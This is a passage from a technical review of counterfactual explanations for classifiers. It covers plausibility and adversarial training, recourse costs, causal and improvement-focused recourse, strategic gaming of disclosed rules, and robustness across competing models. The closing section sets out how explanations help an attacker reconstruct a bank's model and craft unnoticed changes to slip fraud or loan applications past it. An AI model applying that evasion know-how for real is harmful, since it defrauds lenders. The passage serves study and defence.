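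The counterfactuals came from a version of ECCCo, a search that favours inputs that are typical of the target class according to the model. In one condition, the search stopped as soon as the target class had a probability above 0.5, just past the decision boundary. In the other, it continued until the gradient almost vanished or it had taken 1,000 steps, which should lead deep into the network's region for that class. Implausibility is a counterfactual's average distance to the 100 nearest real cases of the target class, so lower is better. The two datasets use different distance measures, so their scores are not comparable.

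| Dataset and training | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Implausibility at the boundary | Implausibility deep in the class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 98.1% | 0.2% | 0.437 | 0.390 |
| MNIST, weak attack | 98.3% | 6.2% | 0.416 | 0.262 |
| MNIST, medium attack | 98.4% | 29.8% | 0.411 | 0.236 |
| MNIST, strong attack | 96.9% | 65.3% | 0.412 | 0.221 |
| Housing, ordinary | 85.7% | 21.7% | 1.673 | 2.358 |
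| Housing, weak attack | 84.0% | 35.0% | 1.390 | 2.632 |
| Housing, medium attack | 81.0% | 57.2% | 1.224 | 2.884 |
| Housing, strong attack | 77.1% | 64.7% | 1.196 | 2.762 |

On MNIST, training against stronger attacks made the digits deep in the class more plausible, and the strongest attack reduced implausibility by 43%. At the boundary, all three robust networks produced more plausible digits than the ordinary one but hardly differed from one another. On the housing data, robust networks did better than the ordinary one at the boundary, by up to 29%, but worse deep in the class.

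Senthilkumar's explanation is that adversarial training on the housing data moved the region the network treats as most typical of a class away from the real cases. Ordinary accuracy fell by more than eight points, which fits this account. The thesis also notes that a slightly altered digit is still the same digit, while a small change to a row in a table can make it describe something quite different. If so, the true label probably varied within ε, and the network was learning some wrong answers.

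The boundary result matters more for recourse (a person's ability to get a better decision by changing things they control), because people usually want the smallest change that works. The result deep in the class depends on the network's energy, which this kind of adversarial training doesn't fully determine either. Senthilkumar also tested only one network design per dataset.

### Counterfactual Training

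The group behind ECCCo, which included Senthilkumar's supervisors, then built counterfactuals into training directly. In each round of *Counterfactual Training*, the program draws some past cases, picks a random target class *y*⁺ for each, and searches for counterfactuals against the model as it currently stands. It also draws a real case *x*⁺ from each target class. The model then learns by minimising

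*L*(*f*(*x*), *y*) + λ₁ · [*E*(*x*⁺, *y*⁺) − *E*(*x′*, *y*⁺)] + λ₂ · *L*(*f*(*x″*), *y*) + λ₃ · [*E*(*x*⁺, *y*⁺)² + *E*(*x′*, *y*⁺)²]

where *E* is the energy, the negative of the model's raw score for a class.

- The first term is the ordinary classification loss.
- The second compares a real case with a finished counterfactual *x′*, one that has reached a set probability of the target class. Training raises the model's score for the real case and lowers it for the counterfactual. As the counterfactuals come to resemble real cases, the two effects cancel out.
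- The third is adversarial training. The search for a counterfactual passes through many intermediate points, and *x″* is the furthest of these at which no feature has moved by ε or more. The model has to give it the original label. The attack therefore costs almost nothing extra.
- The fourth keeps the energies from growing without limit.

Under the third term, a changed input counts as adversarial because the change is small. The group notes that this differs from Freiesleben's definition, which also requires the model to be wrong.

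If a search can't change a feature such as age, its counterfactuals will have implausible ages for the target class, and the second term would penalise the model for that. The program therefore copies the counterfactual's age into the real case before comparing them. In a linear model, the second term changes each feature's weight in proportion to the difference between the feature's values in the real case and the counterfactual. Copying the age makes this difference zero, so the term strengthens the other features and leaves the weight of age unchanged. For a feature that can only rise, the program copies the counterfactual's value only when the real case has a lower one.

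The group proves that this makes a linear classifier less sensitive to the protected feature relative to the others. The proof assumes that features are independent and normally distributed within each class, with the same variances in every class, and that at least one changeable feature helps distinguish the classes. Even then, another feature can serve as a proxy for the protected one, so a model that gives age less weight may still rely on years of employment.

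The group compared the method with ordinary training on nine datasets, four of them artificial. The table shows the results for the other five. The protected feature was age in the four tabular datasets, and the top and bottom five rows of pixels in the digit images.

| Dataset | Implausibility | Cost with protected features | Cost with nothing protected | Successful searches, ordinary → new (nothing protected) |
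|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change | 99% → 68% |
| California Housing | −11% | −44% | +33% | 100% → 100% |
| Credit card default | −10% | +18% | −27% | 100% → 72% |
| Give Me Some Credit | −11% | −66% | +22% | 100% → 94% |
| MNIST | −6% | +35% | +41% | 100% → 100% |

Across all nine datasets, the average cost fell by 18% when some features were protected and rose by about 2% when none were. According to the appendix, costs without protected features fell for most datasets, but its figures show that they rose for five of the nine. Both averages include only successful searches. For credit card default, the 27% reduction excludes the 28% of cases in which the search found no counterfactual. The group replies that longer searches would find more.

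The protection mechanism doesn't explain all the reductions in cost either. Sensitivity to age, measured separately by how much the feature contributes to predictions, fell from 0.20 to zero on the credit card default dataset, where the protected cost rose. It increased from 0.16 to 0.71 on Give Me Some Credit, which had the largest reduction in cost.

Ordinary accuracy hardly changed, except on Give Me Some Credit, where it fell substantially. Accuracy under attack improved greatly on the real datasets. Because the ordinary model's accuracy on Give Me Some Credit collapsed quickly under attack, the group suspects that its higher score there came from meaningless associations. But a fragile association can still help predict who will repay, so the lost accuracy may also mean more wrong decisions.

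To see which terms mattered, the group trained models without the second term and models without the third. Either term alone made models more robust and could make their counterfactuals more plausible. The comparison with real cases improved plausibility most, and adding the adversarial term helped further on Adult and MNIST. Adult has many categorical features, which may have left too few finished counterfactuals for the comparison to work well. On the two credit datasets, the full method improved plausibility no more than its parts did, but it produced the most robust models.

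Of the search methods, ECCCo worked best. REVISE sometimes made plausibility worse, probably because its separate generative model leaves the classifier with little to learn from the counterfactuals it finds.

### The price to applicants

Krishna and colleagues studied what adversarial training does to people who need a better decision. They measure the cost of a counterfactual by its distance from the person's current data, and its validity by the probability that it obtains the desired decision. For a linear model and Wachter and colleagues' search, they bound the difference in cost between the robust and the ordinary model by

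λ(2‖*w*‖ + Δ) / (‖*w*‖(‖*w*‖ − Δ))

Here *w* is the ordinary model's weights, and Δ limits how far adversarial training can move them. Δ equals *N*η(‖*x*‖ + ε√*d*) for *N* rounds of training at learning rate η with *d* features, so the bound loosens as ε grows. For wide neural networks, the bound is the sum of 1/‖*g*‖ over the two models, where *g* is the gradient of each model's score. For C-CHVAE, it is *L*(*r*₁ + *r*₂), the same bound that Pawelczyk and colleagues derived for latent-space searches.

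All three bounds rest on the fact that the sizes of two changes can't differ by more than their sum, so none of them shows which model requires the larger change. The linear bound also starts from a formula with the same extra factor of λ that Pawelczyk and colleagues removed in 2022. As λ approaches 0, so does the bound, although in the loan example removing pets from the model raises the smallest change from 0.6 to 0.8. Another theorem gives a condition under which validity is at least as high for the ordinary model, but its proof derives the condition from the conclusion instead of the reverse.

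The case for a trade-off therefore rests on the experiments. Krishna and colleagues trained logistic regression models and small neural networks on German Credit, Adult and COMPAS, with eight values of ε from 0 to 0.3. They tried several search methods, including Wachter and colleagues' search, C-CHVAE and one that samples random points at growing distances. Recourse always required larger changes to the input for the robust models, and the difference grew with ε on all three datasets. Above ε = 0.2, validity fell to zero on average. Making the networks deeper or wider didn't change the pattern.

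Zero validity doesn't necessarily mean that no counterfactual existed, because the searches had limited resources. With logistic regression, some input always gets the other decision if at least one changeable feature has a nonzero weight and can move far enough. The searches may have stopped too early, or training with such a large ε may have removed nearly all the weights. Applicants receive no advice in either case, but the bank could fix the first problem by searching for longer. In the second case, the model no longer distinguishes between applicants.

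We can't tell from distance alone whether requiring a larger change harms anyone. The table compares the original loan model with two that a bank might get from robust training. In reality, the average applicant would repay if her income rose by 0.9.

| Model's score | Smallest change | Income rise alone | Extra pets alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × income − loans + 2 × pets − 1.8 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
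| 2 × income − loans − 1.8 | 0.80 | 0.90 | Impossible |
| 2 × income − loans − 2.7 | 1.21 | 1.35 | Impossible |

The second model increases the measured distance to the nearest counterfactual by a third, but an honest applicant loses nothing. She needs the same rise in income as before, and the smaller change would have left her with a loan she couldn't repay. The third model doubles the distance, and part of that increase does harm her, because the bank would refuse her even if her income rose by 1.0, which would be enough for her to repay.

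*Counterfactual Training* defends its lower success rates by arguing that the method removes low-effort, implausible and adversarial explanations. That is a good defence for changes like the invented pets, but the plausibility and distance measures don't show how many of the lost counterfactuals were of that kind. The paper also warns that a model's owner could make the model rely more on features such as education, which some groups find harder to change than others. The average effort needed to change an outcome might then fall while the effort for those groups rises.

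To tell a removed shortcut from a loss, a bank would have to compare what its model requires for approval with what actually makes people repay. Averages can hide this difference for individual applicants. For example, the applicant whose income is 0.9 above average and who has slightly fewer pets than most people would repay, but the original model rejects her. The second model approves her. The third rejects her and requires another 0.45 of income, which she doesn't need in order to repay.

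## What happens when people act on a counterfactual

A rejected applicant who spends a year following a bank's advice wants the bank to approve her afterward, and the bank wants her to have become more likely to repay. Both will be disappointed if the bank has replaced its model in the meantime and the new model rejects her. An ordinary counterfactual search shows only that the current model would approve someone with a certain set of values. It doesn't show whether the bank will approve her a year later or whether following the advice will make her more likely to repay.

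### One change leads to others

Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, ask what happens when a person tries to reach those values. In their example, an applicant has a salary of $75,000 and a bank balance of $25,000, and the model approves her if

salary + 5 × balance − 225,000

is at least 0. She is 25,000 points short. If only one feature changes, she needs either a salary of $100,000 or a balance of $30,000. But suppose that people in her position save 30% of their salary. Each extra dollar of salary then adds one point directly and another 1.5 points through her savings, so a raise of $10,000 is enough.

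Working this out takes a structural causal model, a set of equations that describe how each variable results from its causes plus a remainder specific to the person. Here the balance is 0.3 × salary plus a remainder. The calculation has three steps:

1. Find the remainder from her current data: 25,000 − 22,500 = 2,500.
2. Replace the equation for the feature she acts on with its new value, a salary of $85,000.
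3. Recalculate everything that depends on it. Her balance becomes 25,500 + 2,500 = $28,000, which brings her score to exactly 0.

An action of this kind is an intervention. Karimi and colleagues look for the intervention with the lowest cost that leads to the other decision, taking all its effects into account. The cost counts only the changes the person makes herself, so the savings that follow from a raise add nothing to it. The raise moves her data further than an extra $5,000 in the bank would, but its cost is about half as large.

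A recommendation can also fail because changing one feature changes others. A farmer might learn that a higher rice paddy would have had a better predicted yield, but moving uphill by 100 metres also lowers the temperature by about 1°C, so the prediction may not change. Karimi and colleagues prove that changing only the features listed in a counterfactual produces exactly the values in that counterfactual if, and only if, those features don't affect any others. Otherwise the person also has to keep the other features from changing. For example, if the counterfactual has a higher income but the same savings, they would have to take a raise and save none of it.

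The effect also depends on the type of action. An applicant who borrows money from her family adds to her balance but keeps saving, so the old equation still applies, with the loan added. Other features, such as a credit score, can't be changed directly but respond to changes in features that can. A search that holds the credit score fixed for that reason will miscalculate the effect of a raise.

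Karimi and colleagues tried their method on part of the German Credit data. For one 32-year-old man whom the model classed as a risk, the nearest counterfactual changed his age to 38. The easiest intervention was to wait one year and ask for $800 less, which would also shorten the repayment period from 24 months to 22. Across 50 rejected people, acting on the counterfactual would take on average 39% more effort than the easiest intervention for a logistic regression model, and 65% more for a decision tree. Nobody carried out any of these actions, and the comparison assumes that the causal equations, which came from linear regressions on the same data, are correct.

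### Approval without improvement

Karimi and colleagues take account of how the inputs affect one another, but they still aim only for a favourable decision from the model. If declaring more pets would achieve that with less effort than earning more, their method will recommend declaring more pets.

König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, separate acceptance, a favourable decision by the model, from improvement, a favourable change in the real outcome that the model is used to predict. Gaming is acceptance without improvement. This is close to Freiesleben's earlier distinction between changing a model's answer and changing the world. The 2022 paper gives the example of a hospital that uses a model to screen visitors for Covid. Taking cough drops may get a visitor past the screening but doesn't change the risk that they are infected, whereas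 vaccination reduces it.

They argue that advice to game a model is bad for both sides. If a bank promises to honour such advice, it commits itself to wrong decisions. If it makes no promise, the applicant may follow the advice and then find that the model has changed. Any accurate model, on the other hand, should recognise a real improvement. They add that gaming isn't always wrong, since some models are used for morally questionable purposes.

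Their method looks for the action *a* that solves

minimise cost(*a*, *x*) subject to P(*Y* = 1 after the action | do(*a*), *x*) ≥ γ

where *x* is the person's current data, *Y* = 1 is the good outcome, and do(*a*) means that the person actually carries out the action. The person or the bank chooses γ, the required probability of improvement. The model's decision doesn't appear anywhere in the formula.

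The method excludes gaming because its causal model includes the outcome itself, which distinguishes the causes of repayment from its effects and correlates. Acting on a feature that isn't a cause doesn't change the probability of repayment, and the search penalizes every action, so it never recommends acting on that feature. In the three-feature loan example, the method produces the same recommendations as a search with pets held fixed, but nobody has to decide beforehand that pets should be fixed.

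One version of the method uses a complete structural causal model to estimate the effect on the individual. The other needs only a causal graph, which shows what affects what but not by how much, and estimates the average effect among people who share the features that the action doesn't affect. For example, a visitor might learn how much vaccination helps people with the same postcode.

An improved applicant still needs the model's approval. König and colleagues prove that, in the second version, the best possible predictor stays correct on average after people act on causes, as long as no hidden variable influences several of the observed ones and people end up with data of a kind the model has seen. Such actions change how many people have a given set of features, but not how likely someone with those features is to repay. The average score after the action is then γ. If a share η of people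 score above the cut-off *t*, their scores are at most 1 and everyone else's are at most *t*, so γ ≤ η + (1 − η)*t*, which gives

η ≥ (γ − *t*) / (1 − *t*)

With γ = 0.95 and a cut-off of 0.5, the model accepts at least 90% of the group. The first version needs a predictor that also uses the person's data from before the action, but the ordinary predictor also worked well in the experiments.

König and colleagues compared their method with ordinary counterfactuals and causal recourse on four artificial or partly artificial datasets whose true equations they knew. They ran each test ten times with 200 people. The table shows the individual versions with a target of 95%. The refitted models are other models with similar accuracy, trained on the same data.

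| Dataset | Method | Improved | Accepted | Accepted by refitted models | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three causes | Counterfactual | 41% | 100% | 60% | 3.08 |
| | Causal recourse | 49% | 100% | 67% | 2.44 |
| | Improvement-focused | 95% | 100% | 99% | 4.08 |
| Two causes, one effect | Counterfactual | 17% | 98% | 67% | 2.28 |
| | Causal recourse | 23% | 100% | 73% | 2.18 |
| | Improvement-focused | 96% | 98% | 98% | 3.32 |
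| Programming skill | Counterfactual | 0% | 100% | 76% | 1.34 |
| | Causal recourse | 0% | 100% | 66% | 0.11 |
| | Improvement-focused | 98% | 98% | 98% | 11.23 |
| Covid screening | Counterfactual | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0.60 |
| | Causal recourse | 0% | 100% | 99% | 0.54 |
| | Improvement-focused | 95% | 95% | 95% | 1.97 |

In the programming example, an employer predicts whether applicants have senior-level skill. The two older methods recommended that applicants polish their profiles on GitHub, a site for sharing code, for example by adding commits (recorded changes to code). The new method recommended getting a degree or more experience. By the study's measure, this took about a hundred times as much effort as causal recourse, but König and colleagues chose the weights themselves, assigning 5 to each unit of education or experience and 0.0001 to each commit.

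They conclude that other models are unlikely to accept people who follow acceptance-focused advice, but their figures are less clear. On three of the datasets, refitted models still accepted most of the people who followed it, and on the Covid data, nearly all. The refitted models had presumably all learned that symptoms predict infection, so each accepted visitors who hid their symptoms.

The version that uses only a causal graph also fell short of its targets on the Covid data, where 61% of people improved against a target of 75%. König and colleagues attribute this to the comparison group, which can include people the model would have accepted anyway.

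The experiments assume correct causal knowledge, which is rare in practice, and hidden common causes are hard to rule out. Some outcomes, such as being a good hire, are vague. Improvement-focused advice is also a poor basis for a complaint. If a model gives someone a high Covid risk because of their country of origin, the advice won't mention the country, since it isn't a cause. König and colleagues suggest giving such a person other explanations as well.

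### Why errors can rise when people improve

In the dataset with three causes, gaming wasn't possible, yet fewer than half of the people who followed a counterfactual or causal recourse improved. The methods moved people to the cut-off, where the probability of a good outcome is about a half.

When applicants act on counterfactuals, they affect how many mistakes a lender makes overall. Suppose that 100 refused applicants each have a 10% chance of repaying, and that the lender approves anyone whose chance is at least 50%.

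| What the applicants do | Number who would repay | Bank's decision | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | Refuses all | 10 |
| Game the model | 10 | Approves all | 90 |
| Improve to the cut-off | 50 | Approves all | 50 |
| Improve to a 95% chance | 95 | Approves all | 5 |

When everyone improves just enough to reach the cut-off, 40 more people can repay, but the bank's mistakes rise from 10 to 50 because it is now guessing about applicants it used to be fairly sure about. In general, if people start with a chance *p* of repaying and move to a cut-off *t*, the error rate goes from *p* to 1 − *t*, so it rises whenever *p* + *t* is less than 1. A bank that lends only to people with at least a 90% chance of repaying would make 10 mistakes both before and after.

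A higher error rate therefore doesn't prove that the advice did harm. The advice does harm overall only if the new defaulters and the bank lose more than the extra repayers gain. When applicants game the model, there are no extra repayers, and the bank makes more bad loans.

### When people know the rule

People respond to any rule they can discover in much the same way as the applicants in these examples respond to advice. Strategic classification studies this as a game in which an institution commits to a decision rule and people then adjust their data to it. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, credit early work by Moritz Hardt and colleagues (2016) with exploring how such gaming makes classifiers perform worse. Hardt's group showed that finding a near-optimal classifier is computationally intractable in general, but gave an efficient method that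 works under certain assumptions about how hard it is for people to change their data.

Björkegren and colleagues use a simple version of the game. A person whose natural behaviour is *x*₀ receives α + β·*x* under a linear rule, where *x* is the behaviour they choose to show. Changing a behaviour costs ½*c*(*x* − *x*₀)². The person gains by changing it until the next step costs as much as it earns, which happens at

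*x* = *x*₀ + β/*c*

A behaviour changes more if the rule gives it more weight and less if it is expensive to change. Ordinary training ignores this response and fits the rule to *x*₀. A strategy-robust rule instead minimises the expected value of

(*y* − α − β·(*x*₀ + β/*c*))²

where *y* is the decision the institution ought to make. The formula for several behaviours replaces *c* with a matrix, because changing one behaviour can make another easier or harder to change.

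Companies more often retrain their models after people have learned to game them. In a simulation from an earlier version of this work, *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020), manipulation raised the squared error of an ordinary rule from 0.27 to 3,961. Retraining reduced it to 626, then 8.4, then 4.4, and to 1.96 after 1,000 rounds. The strategy-robust rule had an error of 1.94 under manipulation without any retraining. When nobody manipulated anything, however, its error was 9.2, compared with 0.27 for the ordinary rule. Its error under manipulation rose to 10.8 when the designer overestimated manipulation costs by a factor of two and ignored the links between behaviours.

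This approach treats every response as manipulation. Björkegren and colleagues leave out behaviours that cause the outcome, so their model doesn't cover an applicant who responds to a lending rule by paying off her debts. An institution would want to discourage inventing pets and encourage paying off debts, so it has to tell the two apart.

A bank can't tell from its existing records whether customers who respond to its model are improving or gaming it. Imagine two towns where pet owners are more likely than other people to repay their loans, and the difference is the same in both. In one, looking after a pet makes people more careful with money. In the other, wealthier people simply keep more pets. A bank in either town would collect the same data and train the same model, and its customers would respond by getting the same number of pets. Getting a pet would be improvement in the first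 town and gaming in the second. To know which town it is in, the bank needs an experiment or some other source of causal knowledge. John Miller, Smitha Milli and Moritz Hardt make this connection between strategic behavior and causation in their 2020 paper, *Strategic Classification Is Causal Modeling in Disguise*.

An institution that knows this can give less weight to features that people can game. König and colleagues warn that this may reduce accuracy, because such features are often good predictors. In their hospital example, a model that ignored symptoms would miss infected visitors who weren't trying to fool anyone. They prefer to keep the model unchanged and change the advice, but that doesn't help if people discover the rule another way.

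### The Kenya experiment

Björkegren and colleagues tested strategy-robust rules on real people. They recruited 1,557 smartphone owners around Nairobi to keep an app on their phones for about 16 weeks. It recorded when people called or sent texts, which apps they used and over a thousand other features of their phone use, but not the content of their messages. The design imitated digital credit, small loans that lenders grant based on such data. At the time of the study, an estimated 27% of adults in Kenya had such a loan outstanding. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from lending money, so they paid people according to what the app predicted about them, such as whether they had a high income or would do well on an intelligence test.

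In the first phase, they paid each participant to change a single randomly chosen behaviour, for example 3 shillings for every text sent in the evening. In some weeks they asked for no change, which gave them a baseline. They used the responses to estimate how much each behaviour cost to change.

In the second phase, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings if the app classified them as, for example, a high earner. The researchers randomly varied whether the app used an ordinary or a strategy-robust rule, and whether participants knew the rule. Participants who knew the rule received the formula in words. One example started at 200 shillings, subtracted one shilling for every ten texts and another for every ten evening texts, and added five for every ten calls made. These participants could also use on-screen sliders to work out how much different behaviour would earn.

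People mostly changed whatever the researchers paid them to change, sometimes indirectly. When the researchers paid for missed incoming calls, for example, participants also sent more texts, presumably to ask others to ring them. Outgoing messages were easier to change than incoming ones, and texts were easier than calls. Simple totals were easier to change than complicated measures, such as how much the length of someone's calls varied. People who described themselves as good with technology found the measures easier to manipulate.

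The costs differed greatly. According to the online appendix to the latest version, *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026), the cost parameter *c* was 0.035 for texts sent and 0.48 for calls made, in US cents per squared action. By the formula β/*c*, paying one cent per text or call would lead to about 29 extra texts a week but only two extra calls.

Björkegren and colleagues reported in 2025 that disclosing an ordinary rule reduced its performance by 23% (standard error 5.9 percentage points), compared with 9.3% (standard error 4.2 points) for strategy-robust rules. The 2020 version reported losses of 23% and about 8%, and Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight's 2023 version, *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation*, reported 17% and 6%. The exact loss from disclosure is therefore uncertain, but in all three versions ordinary rules lost more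 than twice as much as strategy-robust ones.

The average also combines tasks with different results. For income, the appendix predicts that disclosure would raise an ordinary rule's typical error from $3.57 to $3.88, and a robust rule's only from $3.58 to $3.59. For intelligence, it predicts almost no change for either rule. These figures come from the estimated model of behaviour, not from what participants did. The appendix also reports a cheaper way to estimate the costs, by asking people hypothetical questions about how they would respond. For income, a rule based on their answers had a predicted error of $3.64 after disclosure, so it gained most of the benefit of a robust rule without the first phase of the experiment.

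The rules were not very accurate to begin with. In the 2020 version, the three-feature rules explained about 2% of the variation in income and less than 1% in intelligence scores. They explained 62% of the variation in overall phone activity, as expected for rules based on phone use. A lender with a better model would have more accuracy to lose.

Participants who knew the rule knew more than a counterfactual explanation would have told them, because a refused applicant normally learns about one or a few changes, not the whole formula. The experiment shows how readily people change their behaviour when they know which behaviour is rewarded. At least some of these changes, such as in the number of texts they sent, could hardly have made them richer or more intelligent. The experiment can't show how many applicants would use an explanation to improve instead, because a week of phone use gave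 participants little opportunity to do so.

### The trouble with the nearest counterfactual

An applicant who follows honest advice exactly may still narrowly miss approval, because the nearest counterfactual lies on the decision boundary. In the three-feature loan example, if the bank retrains its model and the constant moves from −1.8 to −1.9, the new model refuses an applicant who has made the smallest change the old model required. If small changes to the model are equally likely to raise or lower her score, she has about an even chance of approval. The refitted models in König and colleagues' first dataset were not much better, accepting 60% of people who had followed a counterfactual.

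Errors in a person's data can have the same effect. If the recorded values can differ from the true ones by a Euclidean distance of up to *e*, a linear score can be too high by up to *e*‖*w*‖, or 3*e* in the loan example, so the applicant has to move an extra distance *e* to be safe. With *e* = 0.1, the smallest reliable change is 0.7 instead of 0.6.

With causal recourse, an error also carries through to the predicted effects of an action. Suppose the bank recorded the balance of Karimi and colleagues' applicant as $25,000 when it was really $24,500. After the $10,000 raise, she would have $27,500, not the $28,000 that the advice assumed. Her score would be 2,500 points too low, and she would need another $1,000 of salary to make up the difference. Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo, Amir-Hossein Karimi and Bernhard Schölkopf studied how fragile this kind of advice is in *On the Adversarial Robustness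 of Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (2021).

A bank could tell everyone to go a little further than the nearest counterfactual, but it would have to find a margin large enough to make the advice reliable without making people work harder than they need to.

### Advice that several models accept

Many models often fit the same data almost equally well. Researchers call these models together the Rashomon set. *ElliCE* (Turbal, Voitsitska and Semenova, 2026) uses this set to calculate the margin.

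They start with a linear model with weights θ̂, which minimise the training loss. The Rashomon set contains all weights θ whose loss is at most ε higher. Turbal and colleagues approximate it with an ellipsoid:

½(θ − θ̂)ᵀ*H*(θ − θ̂) ≤ ε

*H* is the Hessian, a matrix that describes how steeply the loss rises as the weights move away from θ̂. The ellipsoid is narrow in the direction of a weight that the data determine precisely, because the loss rises steeply there, and wide in directions where many values fit the data.

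The lowest score that any model in the ellipsoid gives to an altered applicant *x′* has an exact formula:

θ̂ᵀ*x′* − √(2ε *x′*ᵀ*H*⁻¹*x′*)

The first part is the original model's score, and the second is the largest amount by which a near-equal model's score can fall below it. Turbal and colleagues look for the *x′* closest to the applicant for which this lowest score still reaches the cut-off. The calculation covers infinitely many models without training any. It also favours changes to features whose weights the data determine well.

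To see what this does to the loan example, treat the constant −1.8 as the weight of a fourth feature that always equals 1. Suppose that *H* is 0.2 times the identity matrix and ε is 0.01. The nearest counterfactual has a score of 0 under the original model, but some near-equal model gives it −0.37. A change of length *r* in the best direction satisfies all the models if

3*r* − 1.8 ≥ √(0.1(1 + *r*²))

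which requires *r* to be about 0.73. The applicant has to change about a fifth more than before, and in return no model in the ellipsoid will refuse her.

Turbal and colleagues report that their advice was more robust than competing methods' advice on several tabular datasets, and 10 to 1,000 times faster to compute. The guarantee covers the ellipsoid, which matches the real Rashomon set exactly only for certain models, such as linear regression with a squared penalty on the weights. For neural networks, they keep every layer fixed except the last, so a bank that retrains the whole network can end up with a model that the guarantee doesn't cover.

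Jabbari (2026), in *Optimizing Recourse Under Predictive Multiplicity*, drops the requirement that the models resemble one another. The method, ORPM, takes a list of competing models, which may include neural networks and decision trees, and a budget for how much the applicant can change. It looks for the change within that budget that does best under whichever model is least favourable to her. The search works like a game:

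1. Give every model on the list the same weight.
2. Find the affordable change that minimises the weighted average loss, where a model's loss is higher the further it is from approving.
3. Increase the weight of the models with the highest losses, and repeat.

The search gradually concentrates on the models that are hardest to satisfy. With *n* models and *T* rounds, the solution is within 2*B*√(ln *n* / *T*) of the best possible, plus any error in step 2, where *B* is the largest possible loss. For ten models, 1,000 rounds and a loss between 0 and 1, the square-root term is about 0.1.

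The basic guarantee holds for a change picked at random from those found in the different rounds, which is awkward as advice for one person. If the problem is convex, so that it has no misleading local minima, the guarantee also holds for the average of those changes. For neural networks, step 2 uses a local search that may miss the best change, so Jabbari relies on experiments to show that the method works.

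The experiments used one artificial dataset and five real ones. ORPM often found a change that all the competing models accepted, and it often matched or outperformed methods designed for a single type of model. A larger budget generally helped. Requiring approval from more varied models could make success much less likely, and sometimes no change within the budget satisfies them all. For example, one model might approve only applicants with long-term savings, while another approves only those who have recently invested their money elsewhere.

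Agreement among models is still not evidence of improvement. If every model on the list was trained on the same records and learned that pet owners repay, they may all accept an applicant who invents a pet. In König and colleagues' Covid data, refitted models accepted at least 99% of the people who followed individual causal recourse, but at most 1% of them had lowered their risk of infection enough to count as improved.

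## What counterfactual explanations give an attacker

Unlike an ordinary applicant who games a bank's rule to get one loan, an attacker may want to get many frauds past the bank's model, copy the model, or find out whose records the bank used to train it. Counterfactual explanations can help with all three, but how much they help depends on what the attacker could find out without them.

### One refusal and one counterfactual

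In the three-feature bank example, the model gives income a weight of 2, open loans −1 and declared pets 2. An attacker submits a made-up average applicant, who is 1.8 points short of approval, and the bank refuses. She learns only that this applicant is on the refusal side of the decision boundary, not how far away the boundary is or which features matter.

Suppose the bank also gives her the smallest Euclidean change that would win approval: income up by 0.4, loans down by 0.2 and pets up by 0.4. This gives her a point on the boundary and the direction of the shortest route to it. In a linear model, that direction is perpendicular to the boundary and has the same proportions as the weights, here 2 to −1 to 2. A point and a perpendicular direction determine a flat boundary, so if she knows the model is linear, she can predict every decision the bank will make.

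With L1 distance she would learn less. If the bank answered that an income rise of 0.9 would be enough, she would have one boundary point and would know that no feature has a larger weight than income. If the bank holds pets fixed, she can still work out how much they count by comparing two applicants. The smallest change for the average applicant is then 0.80. If she submits a second applicant who differs only in declaring 0.5 more pets, the smallest change falls to 0.36, and she can calculate the effect of pets from the difference.

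She could also find the boundary without explanations. Starting from the average applicant, she could change one feature until the bank approves, narrow down the crossing point by repeatedly halving the gap, and do the same for the other two features. If she tries changes of up to five standard deviations, about 30 yes-or-no answers locate all three crossing points to within 0.01, which are enough to determine the boundary. The explanation saved her about 30 queries but revealed nothing she couldn't have learned by querying.

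A fair test therefore compares an attacker who has explanations with the same attacker who doesn't. Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK*, a review whose title is short for "systematization of knowledge", write the difference as

Δ = *M*(*A* | *o*, *e*, *K*, *Q*) − *M*(*A* | *o*, *K*, *Q*)

where *M* measures the success of attack *A*, *o* is the model's ordinary output, *e* is the explanation, *K* is what the attacker already knows and *Q* is the number of queries. They reviewed 25 studies of attacks that use explanations to copy models or expose private data. Many of the studies added explanations and improved the attack in other ways at the same time, so their results don't isolate Δ.

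### Evasion

Evasion means altering an input so that a deployed model fails to detect or refuse it. A bank might explain to a customer that its fraud detection model would have let a payment through if the amount had been smaller. The explanation helps an honest customer understand why the bank blocked the payment, but a thief could use it to evade the model by stealing in smaller amounts.

Attackers also want to avoid notice. In a photograph, they can make changes too faint to see, but anyone can read every value on a loan application. Ballet, Renard and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data*, therefore define an imperceptible change as one to features that an expert would be unlikely to check. Their illustration is an applicant who leaves the salary alone and changes the number of pets. Their attack looks for the change *r* that minimises

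*L*(*x* + *r*, *t*) + λ‖*v* ⊙ *r*‖

where *L* measures how far the model is from the desired decision *t*, and *v* ⊙ *r* multiplies the change in each feature by that feature's importance to the expert. This is the usual counterfactual search with a different distance function.

In the loan example, suppose the expert gives income and loans an importance of 1 and pets an importance of 0.25. The best change is to raise income by 0.05, lower loans by 0.03 and raise declared pets by 0.83. This change is longer than the smallest Euclidean change (0.84 compared with 0.6), but nearly all of it is in declared pets, which nobody checks. A bank that holds pets fixed does the opposite and in effect gives pets an infinite weight.

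Ballet and colleagues tested the attack on four credit datasets. It changed the model's decision in 86% to 97% of cases, while DeepFool succeeded in nearly all cases. The attack's changes were on average 1.7 times as large as DeepFool's in Euclidean distance, but 20% to 60% smaller when weighted by importance, which is unsurprising because DeepFool doesn't try to minimise the weighted measure. The attacker had full access to the model and the data, and the correlation between each feature and the outcome stood in for an expert's judgement of importance.

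Cartella, Anunciação and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data*, tested attacks closer to real fraud. They trained a model on German Credit and attacked the 82 test applications it had correctly flagged as risky. They assumed that staff would check 10 of the 20 features, such as the purpose and amount of the loan, and that the attacker couldn't change four others, including age and credit history.

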